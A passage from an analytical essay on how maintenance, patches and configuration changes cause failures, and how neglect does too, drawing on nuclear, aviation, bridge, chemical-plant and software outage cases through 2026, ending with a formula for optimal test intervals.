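| Alarms, displays or a walk through the plant | 5 | 18 |
| The equipment failed when needed | 9 | 8 |
| Not known | 8 | 5 |

Tests were much better at detecting failures here than at Loviisa. The Finnish studies covered every system in the plant, including many that nobody tests on a schedule, whereas the international database covers the main safety equipment. A complete failure is also easier to detect than a wrong reading. Even so, in eight of the 51 cases every backup was already useless when the plant needed it.

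The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes 39 of the 51 failures (76%) mainly to bad procedures. If so, many of the workers followed their instructions. But the figure combines each event's direct cause with how it spread to several items and how the plant responded, so a slip looks more like a procedural failure if a manager reacted by rewriting the procedure. By direct cause alone, 26 failures came from human actions and 24 from inadequate procedures. The analysts also put 28 failures in the longest-lasting group, but 17 of those are there only because nobody knows how long they lasted.

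Neither report can show how often maintenance goes wrong, because the database contains no successful jobs and almost no failures of single items. The database is mainly useful for showing which errors can defeat redundancy altogether. Six of the 51 failures affected more than one reactor, each time through a procedure the reactors shared.

### How the valves at Three Mile Island came to be closed

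In the best-known case of this kind, two closed valves blocked emergency feedwater at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the pumps. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, could not establish why they were closed that day. Staff may never have reopened them after the test. Or the valves may have been reopened and then closed again by mistake, either by someone outside the control room or by the operators in the first moments of the accident.

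People usually tell only the first version. If it is correct, one forgotten step disabled both lines, because the test involved closing both valves. In the other versions, the cause was an operating error and the test was a coincidence.

The core melted mainly because a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape for more than two hours, while the operators, who believed the system was too full, cut back the emergency water supply. The closed valves blocked emergency feedwater for eight minutes. The commission concluded that this made no significant difference to the outcome, although discovering the closed valves added to the operators' confusion.

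Maintenance probably did start the accident, however. The normal feedwater pumps stopped while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. Their work most likely caused the pumps to stop, which made emergency feedwater necessary.

### The risk while a reactor is shut down

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. After a week, this heat is about 0.2% of full power. For a large reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that is 6 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly ten tonnes of water an hour.

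In an outage, staff take apart some of the pumps, generators and transformers that would normally back up the cooling. They may also open the containment, the building that holds in radioactive material. At pressurised-water reactors, operators sometimes drain the coolant until the main pipes are half full, so technicians can work inside the steam generators. This state, called mid-loop operation, leaves much less water to absorb heat if the cooling stops.

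In a mid-1990s study for the NRC, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the chance of core damage during mid-loop operation at the Surry plant in Virginia was about 5 in a million per year, compared with about 40 in a million at full power. Sandia National Laboratories estimated the chance during one stage of a refuelling outage at Grand Gulf in Mississippi at about 2 in a million per year, compared with 4 in a million at full power.

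These annual figures are low only because the risky periods are short. If each plant spent ten days a year in the state that the analysts studied and 330 days at full power, the daily risk in that state would be about four times the full-power risk at Surry and about 16 times at Grand Gulf. The estimates leave out fires, floods and earthquakes, and each covers only part of the time that the plant is shut down.

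An event at the Vogtle plant in Georgia on 20 March 1990 shows how this risk arises. One reactor was in mid-loop operation during a refuelling outage. Staff had taken one of its two emergency diesel generators out of service for maintenance, along with one of the two transformers that supplied its safety equipment from the grid. A truck then reversed into a support for the power line to the other transformer. The remaining diesel generator started but soon stopped, probably because faulty sensors indicated that the engine was too hot. It stopped again on the second attempt.

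After 36 minutes without power, the operators started the generator in an emergency mode that bypassed most of its automatic stops. By then the coolant had warmed from 32°C to 58°C. At that rate, it would have begun to boil about an hour later. The fuel was undamaged. A collision in the yard and an unreliable engine were enough to stop the cooling because maintenance had already taken the other backups out of service.

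Staff at Olkiluoto, the Finnish plant, found about half of the single errors from outages before the outage ended. Laakso and colleagues were reluctant to call those errors harmless, because studies of shutdown risk had already shown that outages could be dangerous. For example, a fault in one cooling pump matters most while the other pumps are dismantled.

Some plants can do part of their maintenance while the reactor is running instead of during an outage. Olkiluoto has four separate subsystems for each active safety function, so staff can take one out of service for a limited time and still have three. At a plant with only two, the same job would leave one subsystem with no backup.

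## Measuring the harm from change: software patches and configuration updates

Pumps and aircraft wear out even if no one works on them, so it is often hard to tell whether a repair or age caused a failure. Software does not wear out, so if a program that ran well for a year fails today, either something in it or around it has changed, or a situation has arisen that never arose before. The change is often a patch, which is new code that fixes a fault, or a new configuration file, which alters the program's settings but not its code. Engineers usually know to the minute when they made such a change, so they can link it to a failure more easily than power station staff can link a repair to one.

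### Early counts at Tandem and IBM

In the 1980s, Tandem Computers sold machines with a spare for every important part, so that customers could repair or extend a machine while it was running. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, counted 166 failures that customers reported over seven months, from a sample of more than 2,000 systems. After interviewing some of the customers, he estimated that customers reported only about half of their failures.

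About a third of the 166 failures were infant mortality, meaning early failures of new products. Gray excluded these, along with failures of discs that had no spare, and sorted the remaining 107 by cause. Maintenance accounted for 25% of them and hardware faults for 18%. Together, infant mortality and maintenance accounted for about half of the 166 failures.

Gray attributed a failure to maintenance if it happened while someone was maintaining the system or adding hardware or software. He admitted that the evidence was usually circumstantial, so a few of these failures may have been coincidences. The rule would also miss a failure caused by a patch installed a week earlier, because it would look like an ordinary software fault. By his count, maintenance brought down each system only about once every 52 years, and he was amazed that people could be so careful.

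A separate Tandem study, however, found that many outages came from bugs whose available fixes customers had not installed. Gray summed up the conflicting advice as "never change it and change it ASAP". He resolved the conflict by treating hardware and software differently. He said customers had to maintain hardware on time, because skipping the work was "disastrous in the long term". He advised them to install a software fix only if the bug was already causing them outages, and otherwise to wait for the next major release and test it carefully before installing it.

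Edward Adams of IBM had given similar advice in 1984. He assumed that each bug causes failures at random, at its own average rate. He found that a small number of bugs with high rates caused most of the failures, and that users met those bugs early in a product's life. Fixing the other bugs before they caused failures brought little benefit, and each fix could contain a new mistake. Once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, Adams thought the typical user should leave most newly found bugs alone until they caused trouble.

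Suppose a bug would strike a given system once in 5,000 years. A customer who keeps the system for ten years has a 0.2% chance of encountering it. If 7% of fixes contain a new bug, and one in ten of those new bugs strikes within the same ten years, installing the fix carries a 0.7% risk of encountering a new bug, so the customer is better off without the fix. A bug that strikes once in 50 years has an 18% chance of striking in that time, so its fix is clearly worth installing.

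This reasoning depends on bugs being triggered at random, but an attacker can search for an input that triggers a very rare security flaw and then send it to every system that has the flaw. Adams's advice therefore suits a payroll program better than a filter against malicious traffic.

### How often a fix is wrong

The 7% in the example comes from an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones, quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a post on a software development blog. Jones thought that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and that the share has exceeded 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

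In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues reported higher figures for four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial one. They sampled fixes for bugs found after release and checked whether each fix was correct. At least 14.8% to 24.4% were wrong and had affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, were wrong most often, at 39%.

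Different definitions probably explain some of the gap between the two estimates. Jones counted only repairs that added a new defect, but a fix can also be wrong because it leaves part of the old bug in place. Operating systems are also among the most complex programs in use. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files they were fixing. This would be evidence that unfamiliarity causes wrong fixes only if such developers made fewer than 27% of the correct fixes.

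These are rates per fix, which the aircraft and nuclear records could not provide. Most published figures for software don't give this rate either, because they come from studying outages and checking whether a change caused them.

### Where Google's 70% comes from

The most quoted of these figures is from Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who created Google's site reliability engineering group, the teams that keep its services running. In *Tenets of SRE* (2017), he wrote that "roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system", but he did not explain how the outages were counted. Roth (2015), also writing about Google, said in *(Un)Reliability Budgets* only that most outages result from deploying a change.

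The figure is probably based on a table in Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers a sample of thousands of postmortems, or written reviews of outages, from 2010 to 2017. Google's standard postmortem template has a place for the trigger, the event that set off the outage. New program versions triggered 37% of outages and new configurations 31%, or 68% in total, while hardware triggered only 2%. The table lists the "top eight" triggers, yet their shares add up to exactly 100%. If Google left out the smaller triggers and calculated the shares from the rest, the true share for changes is somewhat below 68%.

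A trigger is also different from a root cause. A new configuration can expose a bug that has been in the program for years, but an unusual burst of traffic might have exposed the same bug later if the configuration had not changed. A ban on changes would therefore prevent fewer outages than the 68% that changes triggered.

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) reviewed all 103 postmortems that Google had written about its networks over two years and checked whether work was under way at the time of each failure. In nearly 70 cases, engineers were carrying out a planned operation, such as an upgrade or a repair, on the part of the network that failed. Govindan and colleagues warned that the operation was not always the cause.

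In one of their examples, staff switched off a router to replace its power cables. The router belonged to a separate network that connected three redundant controllers. Another router took over too slowly, so two of the controllers lost contact with each other and each took the lead role. A script written for this situation picked one of them, but a software bug had left that controller with wrong information, and all traffic through the site was lost.

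In a later count, *CAPA*, a draft paper by Liu, Scott and colleagues at Google, attributes at least 58% of outages in the company's data-centre networks since 2018 to management operations. The paper describes a system that limits how operators can change those networks. The total time lost to such incidents, adjusted for network size, fell by 82% over five years as Google introduced the system, so the harm from change depends heavily on how people make the change.

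Not every count is so high. *Incidents*, an analysis of outages in a large business, weights each outage by its effect on customers.

| Reported by | Outages | Share linked to change | Rule for linking an outage to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 107 failures of Tandem systems, without infant mortality | 25% | The system failed during maintenance or while someone was adding to it |
| Google | Thousands of postmortems, 2010–2017 | 68% | A new program version or configuration set off the outage |
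| Govindan and colleagues | 103 network failures over two years | about two-thirds | An operation was in progress on the part that failed |
| Liu and colleagues | Data-centre network outages since 2018 | at least 58% | The outage resulted from an operation |
| *Incidents* | One set of outages, weighted by customer impact | about a third | A change set off the outage |

None of these shares measures the risk that a given change will cause a failure. Govindan and colleagues warn against estimating that risk by dividing the number of large failures by the number of network operations. They mention that Google scheduled 58 operations in a typical week, or about 6,000 in two years, which would imply that one operation in 90 caused a large failure. But their postmortems leave out repeats of earlier failures, and the count of 58 leaves out some automated operations.

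Making fewer changes can also cause failures. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a Google payments outage in March 2022. Engineers removed every use of a database field from the code, then deleted the field. But one part of the system was updated so rarely that the running version still needed the field, so customers could not complete their payments.

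### How CrowdStrike's update crashed the computers it protected

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Falcon is a security program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because it can observe more from there. A serious error in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas one in an ordinary program stops only that program.

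Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike frequently sends its sensors files of new detection rules. The company classes these files as configuration data because they do not alter the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the failure developed.

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could apply a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
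2. CrowdStrike tested the new type, but every rule in its automated tests had a wildcard in the 21st position, which means that anything would match. The sensor never tried to read the missing item. The first rules that went to customers had the same wildcard.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st position. An automatic checker approved them because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items.
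4. The sensors tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. They read memory beyond the end of the list, and the computers crashed.

The fault was therefore latent for about five months. Like pump tests that send water through a bypass line, CrowdStrike's tests never used the part that was broken. Microsoft's certification programme could not have caught it either, because it tests each new sensor version with the rule files that exist at the time, and the file that triggered the crashes came later.

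CrowdStrike did not release rule files in stages, so the damage was not limited to the first few thousand computers. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online. Among other fixes, CrowdStrike made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and began releasing new rules to a small group of computers first.

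### Two outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites and filters out attacks on the way. One of its filters estimates the likelihood that each request comes from an automated program, or bot. The filter uses a machine learning model, and a file lists the traits, called features, that the model should consider. Cloudflare sends an updated version of the file to its whole network every few minutes because bot operators change tactics quickly.

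Cloudflare (2025) explained how this file stopped much of its traffic on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions in the database that produces the file, partly to improve security. The change let user accounts see the details of previously hidden tables. The query that builds the file listed columns without specifying a database, so it began to return duplicates. The file normally held about 60 features, and the traffic software had room for 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed, and from 11:28 visitors to many sites saw an error page.

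Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which is normally a precaution, but the file went everywhere at once, so a change to one part of the database could disrupt the whole network. The gradual change also made the problem harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes, producing a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the database and a good one if it ran on an old part. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

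Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real visitors.

The failure on 5 December 2025 began with an attempt to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, a widely used web technology. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of its web traffic. According to Cyber Daily, engineers were increasing the amount of each request that the firewall could hold for inspection from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. During this work they also switched off an internal tool for testing the firewall. That second change went to the whole network at once and triggered a bug in the older version of the traffic software, which had kept traffic flowing in November.

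In these cases, as at CrowdStrike, the failure was set off by a change to settings or data rather than a new version of the program. Engineers often think such changes are safer than new code, and they want to release them quickly to keep up with attackers. But the program has to read the changed file, and an unexpected value can trigger code that nobody has ever run. According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare already released software in stages with automatic rollback, and after the two outages it decided to do the same for configuration.

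Even this improvement programme caused an outage, on 20 February 2026. Engineers were replacing risky manual work with automatic steps, one of which was meant to remove internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Cloudflare (2026) identified this step as what broke. Cloudflare has since finished the programme and says the work would have prevented both 2025 outages.

### The outages of November 2026

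In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, Apple, three large US banks and an internal National Security Agency (NSA) network, in the same week as a nationwide halt to flights. Many people blamed patches. AI tools had made security flaws much cheaper to find that year, and attackers could use the same tools, so organisations were hurrying to install fixes. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

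According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), the security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year before. The ratio is high partly because Microsoft fixed only about 60 in November 2025, a quiet month. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives about 1,400 for October 2026, up eightfold from about 170 a year earlier.

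If 7% of fixes introduce a new defect, 1,200 fixes in a month would introduce about 84, compared with four a year earlier. At the lowest rate that Yin and colleagues found, nearly 180 of the fixes would be wrong. These rates are old and come from other software, and most defects never cause an outage. But they suggest that outages from patches could become much more common even if engineers tested each fix as carefully as before. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that engineers often can't test that carefully, because there are so many updates and attackers can exploit the known flaws while testing continues.

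That month, the Associated Press also covered the separate question of whether patches caused these outages, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

| Who | What they said about the cause | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Rushed fixes for flaws found by AI | Three unnamed people described private talks with Congress to the Washington Sun, as Stanciuc reports |
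| Bank executives | The same | The same three people |
| Office of Senator Mark Warner | Botched patches had a link to the NSA and bank outages | A spokesperson told Forlini |
| Microsoft | Its outage did not stem from AI | Company statement, reported by the Associated Press |
| Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Patching caused the NSA outage, but nothing indicated that the various outages were related | Associated Press; testimony to Congress, reported by The Straits Times |
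| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Companies' patching at times causes "short-term disruption" | Remarks to reporters, in The Straits Times |

The evidence for the link is strongest for the NSA, since Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies and made the statement under his own name. Warner's office agreed, but this may not be independent evidence. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his staff may have heard the claim in the same talks that the unnamed sources described.

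The evidence is weaker for the banks. No bank in these reports has publicly blamed a patch. A source at one major bank told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that the bank was rushing to deal with a wave of patches, which confirms the pressure but not the cause of the outage. The Wall Street Journal, which Stanciuc also cites, reported that most of the organisations blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. Those upgrades were changes, but not necessarily security patches, let alone patches for flaws that AI found.

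The link to the Microsoft 365 outage has the least support. The number of flaws that Microsoft fixed for its customers doesn't show what failed in its own service. However, an ordinary faulty update remains possible even if, as stated, AI was not the cause.

Clayton's two statements are compatible, because outages at a bank and an intelligence agency can be technically unrelated, with different systems and different patches, and still both result from the rush to install fixes. But none of the statements identifies the patch that failed or the system it changed. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare published that information about their own outages, and without it outsiders cannot check whether better testing would have helped.

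Steinhauer expects the wave of outages to pass once companies have fixed the underlying problems in their software, and compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack. Others doubt that every flaw needs such urgent repair. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 newly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. If defenders could predict which flaws attackers would use, they could test the fixes for the others properly before installing them.

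## Measuring the harm from neglect: deferred maintenance and unpatched systems

Skipping a repair or a patch avoids the risks of doing the work and saves money immediately, and usually nothing seems to change. The harm comes later and is harder to count because skipped work doesn't generate a work order.

Suppose a plant has two of the standby pumps described earlier, each of which develops a disabling fault once in ten years on average, and stops testing both. After one year, each pump has about a 10% chance of being dead, and the chance that both are dead is 0.9%. After five years, those chances are 39% and 15%. The risk has grown about fourfold for a single pump but 17-fold for the pair, even though the pumps fail independently. The plant needs the pumps only once in thirty years or so, so it has about an 85% chance of not needing them in those five years. In that case, the manager who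 cancelled the tests would have saved money for five years without an accident.

Delaying repairs also makes them more expensive. GAO, which audits US government agencies for Congress, warns in *Federal Real Property* (2025) that neglected buildings need early replacement, which can cost far more than repairing them on schedule.

### Fern Hollow: sixteen years of inspection reports

On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park, carrying a bus and four other vehicles. Another vehicle drove off the broken end. Nobody died, but two people were seriously injured. Traffic was lighter than usual because of snow and school delays.

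A bridge's drains are a safeguard because they keep water off the steel. NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) traces the collapse to clogged drains. The builders had used weathering steel, which needs no paint because it forms a dense layer of rust that protects the metal beneath. This layer forms only if the steel regularly dries out. At Fern Hollow, water ran down the legs and collected at the bottom with leaves and dirt, so the steel kept corroding. The collapse began at a plate that held one leg together near its foot. The plate had lost about 87% of its thickness, and no other part could take over its load.

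Inspectors recorded the damage as it grew.

| Year | What inspectors reported | What the city did |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A hole of 2 by 4 inches in the southwest leg | No repair |
| 2007 | Stiffening plates on the legs had rusted through and needed reinforcement | No repair, although nearly every later report repeated the advice |
| 2009 | Drains clear after a repair project | Replaced the drainpipes, but put off an anti-rust coating because of the weather and never applied it |
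| 2011 | Some drains clogged again; condition now "poor" | No record of another cleaning |
| 2013 | A hole of 11 by 11 inches | Commissioned a strength analysis, then set a 26-ton weight limit |
| 2018 | A cross-brace in critical condition | Removed the brace |
| 2021 | Holes of up to 12 by 12 inches | No repair |

The city did respond to the most urgent warnings. Over those years, inspectors gave their top priority code to four items: two problems with weight-limit signs, a corroded light pole, and the cross-brace, which could have fallen on someone. They gave the leg repairs a lower code, which allowed 24 months for the work, and classed debris removal as routine. Pennsylvania's tracking system produced reports only on the top two codes, so the reports left out the repairs that mattered most.

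Besides the neglect, engineers had miscalculated how much weight the bridge could bear, partly because the asphalt was nearly twice as thick as the inspection reports stated. The NTSB found that a correct calculation would have led the city to close the bridge. But in computer models, an uncorroded bridge carried that morning's traffic even with the extra asphalt.

About 7% of US bridges are rated poor or worse, and very few of them collapse, so Pittsburgh could not have known from the rating alone that this bridge was about to fall. The city spent an average of $300,000 a year inspecting, maintaining and repairing its bridges from 2018 to 2021. In the year to July 2023, after the collapse, it spent about four times as much.

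### How Alaska Airlines stretched its intervals

Pittsburgh left recommended work undone, but an organisation can also neglect equipment while following an approved schedule. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-83, a single screw turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that keeps the aircraft level. On 31 January 2000, the nut's threads failed on Alaska Airlines Flight 261, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people aboard. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, about 90% of the thread thickness had worn away before the threads failed.

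NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) describes how the maintenance intervals grew. Alaska greased the screw every 500 flight hours in 1987 and, after four extensions, about every 2,550 hours by 1996. The airline also measured the wear on the nut less often, going from every 5,000 hours in 1985 to about every 9,550 in 1996. After the crash, the FAA required greasing every 650 hours and a wear check every 2,000.

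A longer interval makes each mistake more serious. Missing one greasing left the screw without fresh grease for 1,000 hours on the 1987 schedule and 5,100 hours on the 1996 schedule. Mistakes were also easy to make because mechanics had to reach through a small panel and work mostly by feel, and nobody had to check the result. Investigators found dry residue blocking the passage that carries grease to the threads. A mechanic could therefore have done the job on time without lubricating the threads, and more frequent greasing would have helped only if someone had noticed the blockage.

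The wear check was the backup for such mistakes. Alaska last checked this aircraft in September 1997, nearly 9,000 flight hours before the crash. The manufacturer recommended a check at least every 7,200 hours, which would have given the airline another chance to find the worn threads. But Alaska had set its interval at 30 months with no limit on hours, so the number of flight hours between checks grew as its aircraft flew more each month.

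Little evidence supported these extensions. Alaska justified the 1996 change to the wear check with the maintenance histories of five aircraft, which it presented to support a longer interval for a whole group of tasks. The NTSB thought that the airline and the FAA had treated the lack of recorded trouble with the screw as enough reason to check it less often. In Nowlan and Heap's time, airlines took sample parts apart before extending an interval. The manufacturer had also raised its own recommended greasing interval to 3,600 hours without consulting its design engineers, so Alaska was still greasing the screw more often than the manufacturer advised.

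Airlines routinely extend maintenance intervals, and most extensions do not lead to a crash. Alaska's were unusually dangerous because the part had no backup and the airline was both greasing and checking it less often.

### Four weakened safeguards at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The two reacted and gave off heat, and more than 40 tons of the chemical escaped as gas while people in the surrounding neighbourhoods slept. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800 and cites estimates that up to 200,000 people suffered illness, disability or early death.

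The plant had four safeguards against such a release.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Slow the reaction in the tank | Not working |
| Scrubber | Neutralise the vapour | Switched off, though it may have neutralised some |
| Flare tower | Burn vapour that got past the scrubber | Out of service because of corroded pipes |
| Water curtain | React with gas outside the plant | Corroded, and too small for a release of this size |

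Union Carbide's own investigation, quoted on the campaign page *The Crime of Union Carbide*, found that the refrigeration had been off since June. The liquid was at 15 to 20°C when it should have been near 0°C. The company conceded that a lower temperature would have "considerably extended the time available for corrective action". This admission is credible because the company had good reason to play the problem down.

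If each of the four safeguards had been out of action a tenth of the time for unrelated reasons, all four would have been out together for less than an hour a year. But the same managers were responsible for all of them. Investigators blamed staff cuts, high turnover, poor upkeep and a failure to act on safety inspections, any of which could weaken every safeguard.

The water curtain was too small, and better maintenance would not have changed that. The flare tower was shut down for a repair made necessary by corrosion, which removed a safeguard while the plant still held tons of the chemical.

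### What the backlog figures measure

Accidents like these are too rare to show how common neglect is, so people often cite the cost of overdue repairs instead. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) grades US infrastructure every four years. According to ASCE's *Up from an overall grade of ‘C-‘ in 2021* (2025), the latest overall grade was a C, the best since it began grading in 1998. Yet the gap between planned spending and what ASCE thinks is necessary grew from $2.59 trillion to $3.7 trillion in four years. ASCE's *5 key takeaways from the 2025 report card for America’s infrastructure* (2025) puts the total need at $9.1 trillion.

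The society has an interest in reporting a large number, because its members design and build these projects, and its announcement urges lawmakers to keep up spending. Inflation would also account for nearly half of the gap's growth, since US consumer prices rose by about a fifth over those four years.

Government auditors have less to gain. GAO's *Installation Maintenance* (2026) reports that overdue maintenance at the US Department of Defense rose from $137 billion in 2020 to $285 billion in 2025. The armed services have been funding about 80% of their estimated need for routine upkeep, below their goal of 90%. However, the backlog figures come from the department, which would receive any money for repairs.

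The missing 20% is too small to directly explain the increase. The department requested nearly $20 billion for upkeep and improvements together in 2025. Even if all of that had been for upkeep, the shortfall would have been about $5 billion a year, or $25 billion over five years, while the backlog grew by $148 billion. Skipped small repairs may have turned into large ones, as at Fern Hollow. But prices also rose, older buildings wore out, and the services may have counted the backlog more thoroughly. GAO found the department's repair records too unreliable to judge how well its maintenance works, so those records are unlikely to show how much of the increase came from neglect.

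CoStar's *US government property portfolio needs $50 billion in deferred upkeep* reports a simpler comparison, made by a government review board, for civilian federal buildings. For decades, the agency that manages these buildings received about 0.375% of their replacement value for maintenance and repairs, while the industry recommendation is 2% to 4%. If these are annual rates, a building would receive less than a fifth of its replacement value over fifty years, compared with at least its full replacement value at the recommended rate.

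All these figures measure the cost of repairs rather than the danger of leaving them undone. Resurfacing a car park can add more to a backlog than fixing a broken fire alarm, and clearing the drains at Fern Hollow would have added almost nothing.

### How quickly attackers use known flaws

Software doesn't wear out, so neglecting it means leaving a publicly known flaw unpatched. The security firm VulnCheck compares each flaw's publication date with the date of the first evidence of exploitation. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports another 495 for the first half of 2026.

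| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

Quick patching can do little about the flaws in the top row. But about 60% of all the flaws in the table had been public for more than a month before the first known attack, so anyone who installed an available fix within a month would have been protected. The true share is probably lower, because VulnCheck can only date attacks that somebody noticed. Each flaw also counts once in the table, whether it let attackers into one company or thousands.

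Attackers did not become noticeably faster by this measure. They exploited 38% of the 2025 flaws within a month of publication and 39% of those from early 2026. However, Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, confirmed attacks on 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

The count seems to have risen faster still in the second half of 2026. The Straits Times reported in mid-November that VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws. If VulnCheck counted these in the same way as the 495, attackers started using new flaws more than twice as fast after June as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers used stayed at about 1.4% only because disclosures grew just as quickly.

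Many of the new disclosures come from AI tools. VulnCheck stresses in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) that attackers have used "only 1.3%" of the flaws found with AI, or 14 of 1,061. That is almost the same as the share for all flaws, which makes the figure less reassuring.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by WordPress, Drupal and many other web platforms. In October 2026, two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports that the flaws have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10 and that details leaked before the planned announcement.

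PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies also saw attempts before the release. Security agencies told operators to patch at once or take their systems offline, according to *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026). These reports show that attackers tried to use the flaws, but not how many organisations they broke into.

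InfoQ describes many operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether they had installed it. They could have done much of this in advance. An out-of-date software list is also a form of neglect, and it has no visible effect until an emergency.

On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the October work had only partly fixed, so operators who had patched within hours had to patch again.

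### What the 1.4% means for patching everything

The 1.4% is a rough estimate of the chance that attackers will use a given flaw. If the mid-November count includes older flaws that attackers first used in 2026, as VulnCheck's half-year count does, the share for flaws disclosed that year is lower. But attackers will start using some of the 2026 flaws in later years, which will raise the share.

Suppose an organisation installs 1,000 fixes chosen at random. About 14 of them (1.4%) close a flaw that attackers use somewhere. If 7% of fixes introduce a new defect, as Capers Jones estimated, the organisation also gains about 70 defects, or five for every exploited flaw it closes. If attackers who use a flaw always reach this organisation, patching everything is worthwhile when a break-in costs more than five times as much as an average defect. If they reach it only one time in ten, a break-in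 must cost more than fifty times as much. A break-in probably does cost that much for many organisations, since it can expose every customer's data, while most defects never cause an outage.

The organisation also cannot safely ignore the fixes, even though 98.6% of flaws go unused. If it leaves 50 randomly chosen flaws open, there is about an even chance that attackers somewhere will use at least one of them.

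Defenders can improve the odds considerably by choosing well which flaws to fix first. Suppose they can pick 100 of the 1,000 flaws, and those 100 include nine-tenths of the flaws that attackers will use. Rushing out those 100 fixes closes about 13 exploited flaws and adds seven defects. Attackers will use only one or two of the other 900 flaws, so defenders have time to test those fixes properly.

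But somebody still has to install those 900 fixes. Pittsburgh also sorted its repairs by urgency and made the most urgent ones, and its bridge fell because repairs further down the list were left undone. In the first half of 2026, 55 of the 495 newly exploited flaws had been public for more than four years.

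## Choosing how often to test, repair or patch

More frequent interventions reduce the harm from neglect but increase the harm from maintenance. For a simple safeguard, a few estimated rates are enough to calculate the interval that minimizes total harm.

### A pump that is out of service during its own tests

Suppose technicians test a standby pump every T hours, and faults arise at a constant rate λ. The chance that the pump has developed a fault t hours after passing a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises from zero to about λT over the interval, so it averages about λT/2.

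A technician may also leave the pump unable to work after a test. If this happens after a fraction ε of tests, and the next test always reveals it, the pump is unavailable for a fraction ε of the time. The test interval doesn't change this fraction, because halving the interval doubles the number of errors but halves how long each one lasts.

Finally, each test takes the pump out of service for τ hours, or a fraction τ/T of the time. The total is:

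unavailability ≈ λT/2 + ε + τ/T

Lengthening the interval T raises the decay term at a rate of λ/2 and lowers the downtime term at a rate of τ/T². The best interval is T = √(2τ/λ), where these rates are equal. The minimum unavailability is ε + √(2λτ).

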